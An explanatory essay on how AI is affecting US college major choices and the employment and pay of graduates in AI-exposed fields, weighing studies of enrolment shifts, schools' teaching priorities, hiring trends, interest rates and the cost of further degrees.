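Computer science and computer programming each lost more than a tenth of their students at American colleges in the 2025–26 academic year, while numbers in healthcare and engineering rose by about 3% on average, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis described in *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The bank's economists scored more than 180 majors by the risk of automation in the jobs their recent graduates held. Majors with a higher risk lost students relative to the others, a pattern that did not exist before 2024–25. The economists think students may be reacting faster than they did to earlier technological changes because AI is so much in the news.

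Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organisation in Washington, seemingly found the opposite. They sorted 39 groups of degrees by exposure to AI and found that enrolment in the most exposed fifth was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. Enrolment in computer science had declined, but growth in other exposed degrees, such as engineering, more than made up for it.

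The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of the years since 2017 came before ChatGPT, so growth over the whole period is weak evidence of how students responded to it. When Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared only 2024 with 2025, computer science fell by 8%, and more exposed degrees tended to do worse, though this pattern narrowly missed statistical significance. The studies also classify engineering differently. The second study, which uses the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, counts it as highly exposed, while Lichtenberg describes it as one of the less exposed fields that gained students. It seems safest to conclude that students are avoiding computing rather than every field that researchers label as exposed.

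Opinion surveys don't settle whether students are moving away from fields exposed to AI. In a poll by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 42% of bachelor's students said they had reconsidered their field because of AI, and 16% said they had already changed it. But the pollsters did not ask whether AI had made students favour more exposed fields or less exposed ones, and some may have moved towards exposed fields to learn to use the technology.

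Students are mostly exchanging one technical education for another rather than moving to general education, since computer science, nursing and engineering all prepare people for particular kinds of work. If employers still want as many programmers in 2030, the cobweb model predicts that those who stayed in computer science will benefit from the smaller class. If AI has reduced demand by then, scarcity may not help them. Lichtenberg also notes that nursing programmes have limited places, which restrains the supply of nurses and tends to protect their pay.

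There is less evidence of a rush to trade schools. Deccan Chronicle's *Job Forever* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes the skilled trades as booming among young Americans. It gives the example of a New Yorker who spent three years at a private college before enrolling at a technical school to become an electrician. It also cites a survey by the payroll company ADP, in which only 22% of people aged 27 to 39 who used AI several times a week thought their jobs were safe from elimination. Such worry could well lead people to enter the trades, but one student's story and a survey about job security are poor measures of how many have done so.

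### Schools that teach what AI makes easy

Schools may send students in the wrong direction even when the students are paying attention. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, observes that AI tutors are especially good at teaching skills with clear rules and checkable answers, such as basic programming. Those may also be the skills AI can most easily replace at work. A school that sees only the better teaching results will spend more time on these skills just as employers start to pay less for them.

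In the model, a school divides a fixed number of hours, T, between two skills. Skill A might be routine coding, and skill B negotiation or critical thinking. The school maximises:

p_A × f_A(t) + p_B × f_B(T − t)

Here t is the time spent on skill A, the f terms are how much of each skill students learn in the time given to it, and p_A and p_B are what the skills are worth in pay. Peterson compares a "naive" school, which keeps using the old values of p, with an informed one that foresees how AI will change them. The mismatch is the difference in the time the two schools give to skill A, as a share of T.

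Suppose learning grows with the square root of time, two skills start out equally valuable, and students have T = 1,000 hours to divide between them. Each skill gets 500 hours. AI then makes teaching skill A 50% more effective but halves its value at work. The naive school notices only the first change and raises skill A to 692 hours, while the informed school accounts for both and cuts it to 360. The mismatch between the two schools is 33% of students' time. At the new wages, the informed school's students have skills worth about 6% more than the naive school's.

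Peterson proves that the mismatch keeps growing as AI spreads, provided that the loss of value at work outweighs the gain in teaching. But if skill A lost only a fifth of its value in the example, the informed school would also teach more of it, about 590 hours. The naive school would still add too many hours, but it would be right to add some.

Peterson's evidence for the link between the two effects is tentative. Twenty educators, not chosen to be representative, each rated how much AI would help to teach eight skills. Peterson compared their ratings with a language model's ranking of how easily AI could replace each skill at work within five to ten years. Across 90 skills, the ratings and the ranking were moderately correlated, at 0.377 on a scale from −1 to 1. In about 69% of pairs of skills, the one that AI would help more to teach was also the more replaceable. Peterson acknowledges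 that these are predictions by a few educators and a language model, not measurements of learning or wages.

Students in the cobweb model fail to foresee what other students will do, while the school in Peterson's model fails to connect AI's effects in the classroom with its effects at work. The fall in computer science enrolment suggests that many students have made this connection themselves, but they can choose only their course, and teachers still decide how to spend class time.

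Peterson's warning applies to both kinds of education. A general course can fill up with grammar drills and standard mathematics problems because AI teaches them well, and a technical course can fill up with routine coding for the same reason. In an extension of the model, the value of a skill depends on how far students take it. Basic coding may stay useful for understanding what AI produces, and advanced coding for directing it, while intermediate coding loses the most value. A school would then do better to teach a little programming to everyone and a lot to a few than to train most students to the level of a junior programmer.

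## Graduates' jobs and pay by field since 2022

Students who turned away from computer science had some reason to worry about finding a first job. Among Americans who have finished a bachelor's degree since ChatGPT's release, job-market outcomes have worsened most for graduates in computing and other fields with high exposure to AI. Many of these fields are technical, but nursing and teaching are technical too, and they are among the least exposed. Computing graduates still earn more than most other graduates because their lead in pay was so large.

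### First jobs after exposed degrees

*Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, links graduates' college records to administrative records of their jobs and earnings. The records cover graduates wherever they find work, as Hill (2026) points out in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*. The study therefore includes computer science graduates who end up working in restaurants, whom a study of programmers would miss.

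A degree subject has no tasks of its own, so the researchers scored each one by the jobs that its recent graduates held before language models spread, as Orr and colleagues explain in an earlier abstract. In simplified form:

exposure of a major = Σₖ (share of its graduates in occupation k × exposure of occupation k)

Suppose 60% of a major's graduates become programmers (exposure 0.8), 20% become managers (0.5) and 20% work in shops (0.2). The major scores 0.48 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.62. Orr and colleagues sorted majors into ten groups by exposure score and kept each major in the same group. Otherwise, a major whose graduates could no longer find programming jobs and went to work in shops would have looked less exposed.

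*AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) lists computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering among the majors most exposed to AI, and nursing and education among the least. In the most exposed tenth of majors, the chance of having a job in the quarter after graduation fell by 5 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, and initial earnings fell 13%. Losses of this size normally follow graduation into a large recession.

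The losses in employment and pay compound. If 80 of every 100 graduates used to find work in that first quarter and earned $15,000 each, together they earned $1.2 million. With 75 in work at $13,050 each, they earn about $979,000, or 18% less.

About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the sectors that hired these graduates. The other half came from a shift from well-paid sectors, such as information and professional services, to low-paid ones, such as restaurants and shops. The gaps shrank with time since graduation, and graduates who entered the job market after ChatGPT was released changed jobs more often. Some of them probably took a poor first job and then found a better one. But the most exposed group had not fully recovered by the end of the study.

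Graduates who start out in jobs that don't require a degree can stay in such jobs for years. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) cites an analysis by the Strada Institute and the Burning Glass Institute in which 52% of graduates held jobs that didn't require a degree within a year of leaving college, and 45% did a decade later. That analysis covers graduates in general, so it can't show how long the losses in computing will last.

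Nursing and education degrees are technical too, so these results don't show that technical education as a whole has lost value. The study also measures losses relative to less exposed majors. If hospitals were short of nurses after the pandemic and hired new graduates more readily, computing graduates would show a relative loss even if their own prospects hadn't changed.

General degrees are harder to place because their exposure depends on the index. TidyTuesday's *Fields Sit at Different AI Exposure, but Pay Ignores It* (2026) ranks 285 majors by exposure and gives the median percentile for each broad field:

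| Field | Median exposure percentile |
|---|---|
| Interdisciplinary studies | 81 |
| Foreign languages | 79 |
| Social sciences | 72 |
| Computer science | 71 |
| Engineering | 55 |
| Visual and performing arts | 20 |
| Health professions | 20 |

In this ranking, languages degrees are more exposed to AI than computer science degrees, and engineering degrees are close to the middle. Choosing a general degree could therefore easily have increased a student's exposure, even if they chose it to avoid AI.

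In *Graduation Disruption*, McClure (2026) plotted the Census study's results by major. Employment fell between 2022 and 2024 in every field whose exposure to AI was more than one standard deviation above average. It also fell in some fields that do not seem unusually affected by AI, such as intercultural and international studies, so exposure doesn't explain every decline.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

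Other researchers sort young workers by occupation or industry instead of by degree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations.

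Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The 19% figure combines these two changes. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. There would have been 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others, and 89 is 19% below 110. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so it would be wrong to say that AI has eliminated a fifth of young people's jobs.

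Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, and it grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work. The pattern remained after excluding technology firms and computing occupations, so programmers alone can't account for it.

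Base pay did not change in the same way as employment. This finding and the 13% fall in graduates' earnings can both be true because the two studies cover different people. If a software firm hires fewer new programmers but pays them as much as before, their average pay holds steady, while the average for computer science graduates falls because more of them work elsewhere.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and identify several weaknesses. The gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and the sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations. Some of the trends had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic.

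Controlling for the education levels of occupations also shrinks the gap. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything that made firms less eager to hire young graduates would look like an effect of AI. Comparing occupations with similar levels of education removes that influence. But if AI replaces the knowledge that graduates bring, controlling for education also removes part of AI's own effect, so the smaller estimate is not necessarily more accurate. Neither estimate separates graduates by field, such as history from engineering.

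Administrative data from the Census Bureau support the payroll findings. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) grouped employers by industry and state and looked at workers aged 22 to 24. In the fifth most exposed to AI, their employment fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Employment in less exposed industries was stable. Software and information technology dominate the most exposed fifth, but Tucker found the same link between exposure and weaker hiring in most sectors.

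The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the same rate means fewer openings for new graduates if firms employ fewer young workers. A firm with 100 young workers and a hiring rate of 40% hires 40 a year. If its young workforce shrinks to 80, the same rate means 32 hires a year.

Dallas Fed research reaches a similar conclusion. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, September 2026) reports evidence that firms want fewer people in jobs where AI can do the tasks more efficiently. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Dodini and Smith) finds signs of the same change in millions of online job advertisements in Texas. Two-thirds of surveyed Texas firms used AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier.

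The effect on the whole economy is still small. The Dallas Fed earlier calculated that if every young worker missing from the jobs most exposed to AI had become unemployed, national unemployment would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points since November 2022. This is compatible with large losses in a few fields because new graduates in those fields are a tiny part of the workforce.

### What had changed before ChatGPT

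Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that some of these losses began before firms could use AI, so AI is unlikely to have caused all of them. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each broad group of occupations. People in highly exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than people in construction or cleaning. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and the risk in exposed occupations then levelled off.

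Several other things happened in early 2022. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and job advertisements for software developers peaked and then fell sharply. A tax change also required firms to deduct developers' salaries over five years instead of all at once. Frank and colleagues treat the tax change's effect as a hypothesis and don't claim that any one of these factors was decisive.

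Measuring a fall in pay from 2022 can exaggerate it if pay was unusually high that year. Suppose starting pay in computing rose from $70,000 in 2019 to $80,500 in 2022, then fell back to $70,000 in 2024. Pay would be down 13% from 2022 but unchanged from 2019. The Census study uses 2022 as its benchmark. Hill notes that relative earnings in the most exposed majors were already weakening before ChatGPT, though they fell substantially further afterwards.

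This objection applies less to the payroll data. By November 2022, the relative position of exposed occupations had already returned to about its pre-pandemic level. The later fall therefore took young workers' employment in those occupations below that level, rather than just undoing a temporary boom.

Researchers disagree about how much interest rates explain weaker employment in work exposed to AI. When Frank and colleagues allowed exposed occupations to respond more strongly to interest rates, exposure to AI after ChatGPT added almost nothing to their explanation of unemployment risk. Tucker, however, found that exposed industries are not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates. Tucker estimates that these changes could explain at most a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment, or about 3 of the 12 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point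 out that the employment gap kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

Unemployment claims are a poor test of whether firms stopped hiring beginners. Most people who claim have lost a job, and a new graduate who has never had one usually can't claim. Firms could therefore hire fewer beginners with almost no change in claims.

Frank and colleagues deal with this by also using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT came out, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were less successful than earlier classes at getting jobs highly exposed to AI, and at getting well-paid jobs in general. Neither shortfall jumped when ChatGPT appeared. This is better evidence that the trouble began with something other than language models.

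The decline's early start doesn't rule out a growing effect from AI later. The LinkedIn data end in December 2024 and the unemployment data in October 2025, and AI systems have since become able to do much more of a beginner's work. The most plausible explanation is that higher interest rates and the end of the technology boom started the decline and AI has since added to it, though how much is still unknown.

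### Courses that cover what AI can do

Frank and colleagues also tested whether students are worse off for learning to do things AI can do. They compared about 3 million course syllabuses with the tasks of American occupations and scored each graduate's education by how much it covered tasks exposed to language models, such as coding and writing. They looked at the first jobs of about 1.26 million graduates.

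Graduates whose coursework was more exposed to AI did slightly better after ChatGPT's release than before it. For a one standard deviation increase in exposure, first-job pay rose by 0.007 standard deviations and the job search shortened by 0.024 standard deviations. If a standard deviation is about 50 log points for pay and eight months for search time, these effects amount to only about $175 on a $50,000 salary and six days of searching.

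Jobs more exposed to AI lost much of their pay advantage after ChatGPT's release. Before the release, a job with exposure one standard deviation higher paid 0.089 standard deviations more, but afterwards it paid only 0.027 more. In the main estimates, coursework exposed to AI offset part of that loss. For the length of the job search, this offset disappeared when the researchers grouped people by graduation year instead of by the date they started work.

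These results differ from those of the Census study, in which graduates of exposed majors lost 13% of their earnings, partly because the two studies hold different things constant. Frank and colleagues compare people in the same sector and adjust for the usual pay in their type of occupation, so a computer science graduate who works in a shop is compared mainly with other people in retail. This leaves out much of the loss from being pushed into a low-paid sector. In the Census study, such moves account for about half of the loss.

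The data differ too. Frank and colleagues use salaries that a commercial model estimated from job titles and other information, and they exclude people who found no job within three years. The latest syllabuses are from 2017, so the study can't show whether courses that teach students to use AI lead to higher pay. Students also choose their courses, and the most able may prefer programmes with more coding.

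The study is still useful evidence against the idea that skills such as coding and writing are not worth learning now that AI has them. It isn't evidence for general education over technical education, or the reverse, because both teach those skills.

### Recent graduates as a whole

Surveys of all recent graduates show a weak job market but no collapse. In the second quarter of 2026, 5.6% of them were unemployed and 42% were in jobs that don't usually require a degree, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited by Gioino.

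Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to test whether unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 jumped in the summer of 2026. They thought firms might by then first be using AI enough for an effect to show. Unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but that measure showed no significant increase either.

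Fairlie and Wu's comparison of 2026 with the previous four years is the most recent evidence, and it counts against predictions of mass unemployment among graduates. It is weaker evidence against a slower effect, because if AI had already reduced hiring between 2023 and 2025, part of its effect would be in the baseline. An average over all fields can also hide a loss in some. If the most exposed majors made up a tenth of graduates and their employment fell by 5 points, employment among all graduates would fall by only half a point.

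Recent graduates also had trouble finding work years before AI could have caused it. According to Money, they were less likely to be unemployed than the workforce as a whole until 2018, and they have been more likely to be unemployed since then. The share of workers with a degree kept growing over this period, which may have weakened graduates' position, as the race model predicts.

Remote work is another possible cause. Three economists argue that employers avoid hiring beginners into dispersed teams because beginners are harder to train from afar (FOX 29, *Blame this, not AI, for rising unemployment among young college graduates*). Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in 2017–2019 and 3.7% in 2022–2025. Fairlie and Wu found some link between unemployment in 2026 and occupations that can be done remotely. However, the gap in the payroll data persists after adjusting for remote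 work.

The general shortage of vacancies probably matters more than either. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young workers' worsening position between April 2023 and December 2025 to a fall in job openings of all kinds. Demand for AI-related jobs accounted for a smaller but meaningful share, particularly among graduates looking for their first job.

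The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has also risen only slightly over the past three years, and EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that it is still lower than in 2017. EIG's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no sign that young graduates with AI-exposed degrees were moving into work outside their fields.

Different samples could explain why that last result seems to contradict the Census study's finding about restaurants and shops. EIG used a survey of young graduates in general, many of whom found jobs before ChatGPT. If firms mostly cut hiring, those graduates keep their jobs and the average changes slowly. The Census study follows each new class from graduation, so it would show the change sooner.

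### Losing the most and still earning more

The field with the largest losses can still be the best paid. The next table illustrates this with invented starting salaries and employment rates, applying the losses from the Census study only to computing.

| | Computing graduate, before | Computing graduate, after | General graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay if employed | $80,000 | $69,600 | $50,000 |
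| Chance of having a job | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Expected yearly pay | $64,000 | $52,200 | $40,000 |

The computing graduate's lead in expected pay has roughly halved, from $24,000 to $12,200. Computing graduates have lost more since 2022 than the graduates they are compared with, but they are still better off.

The loss also looks smaller over a career if it fades. If the $10,400 cut in pay shrinks in equal steps and is gone after five years, the computing graduate loses $31,200 in total, about one year of the old pay advantage. If the cut is permanent, it costs $416,000 over 40 years. Nobody can yet know which is closer to the truth, because the first graduates affected have been working for less than four years. Choi and colleagues found that pay in computing and engineering keeps up with pay in other fields over a career, but the people they studied mostly started work long before AI could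 write code.

Real data show the same difference between changes and levels. McClure matched the Census study's majors to the New York Fed's figures on early-career pay and found that computing graduates still earned high wages compared with most other graduates. In TidyTuesday's data, the median starting salary across all majors is $41,189. All 38 engineering majors are above that figure and all 10 visual and performing arts majors are below it, although the arts are much less exposed to AI.

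Unemployment rates give a different ranking. In 2024, 7% of American computer science graduates were unemployed, compared with 5.1% of philosophy graduates, according to New York Fed figures cited in *The AI era is exactly the wrong time*, a Times Higher Education argument against closing a philosophy department. Defenders of the liberal arts often use such comparisons, but unemployment rates don't measure the quality of graduates' jobs. They count a computing graduate who holds out for a software job as unemployed, but not a philosophy graduate who takes a café job. In the New York Fed's figures for 2023, about 41% of recent philosophy graduates worked in jobs that didn't usually require a degree, compared with about 17% of computer science graduates.

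By itself, the high unemployment rate in computing is also weak evidence about AI. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* found that, up to 2023, the majors most exposed to AI had mixed results, and some had lower unemployment than before the pandemic. The Census study is more informative because it covers later classes and measures change within each group of majors.

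### When a low-exposure degree costs too much

Some students may respond by taking a further degree in a field with little exposure to AI, such as education or nursing. Whether this is worth it financially depends partly on fees and the pay lost while studying, which exposure scores don't measure.

Suppose a master's degree costs $30,000 and raises a teacher's pay by $3,000 a year. A teacher who earns it in the evenings while still working breaks even after 10 years, or after about 12 if later pay is discounted at 3%. For a teacher who leaves a $50,000 job for two years to study full time, fees and lost pay total $130,000. Forty years of the same raise would bring in only $120,000, so the degree would lose money even if AI never affected the teacher's job.

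A nurse whose master's degree leads to work as a nurse practitioner could do much better, because that is a different occupation with higher pay. If the degree costs the same $130,000 but raises pay by $30,000 a year, the nurse recovers the cost in less than five years. Both degrees are in fields with low exposure to AI, and their returns differ because of what employers pay for the extra qualification.

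Estimated returns also vary widely between individual programmes. *Does College Pay Off?* (2024), by Preston Cooper of the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity, an American think tank, estimates lifetime gains after subtracting fees and the pay students lose while studying. Nearly half of master's programmes left students financially worse off. Engineering, computer science and nursing had some of the highest net returns among bachelor's degrees, though some of these fields are highly exposed to AI and others are not. The earnings data mostly predate any effect of AI, so the estimate for computer science may now be too high. But computing had a large margin to begin with, and a student who gave it up for a costly degree that raises pay only slightly would be sure to lose money, whereas the drop in computing's returns may not happen.
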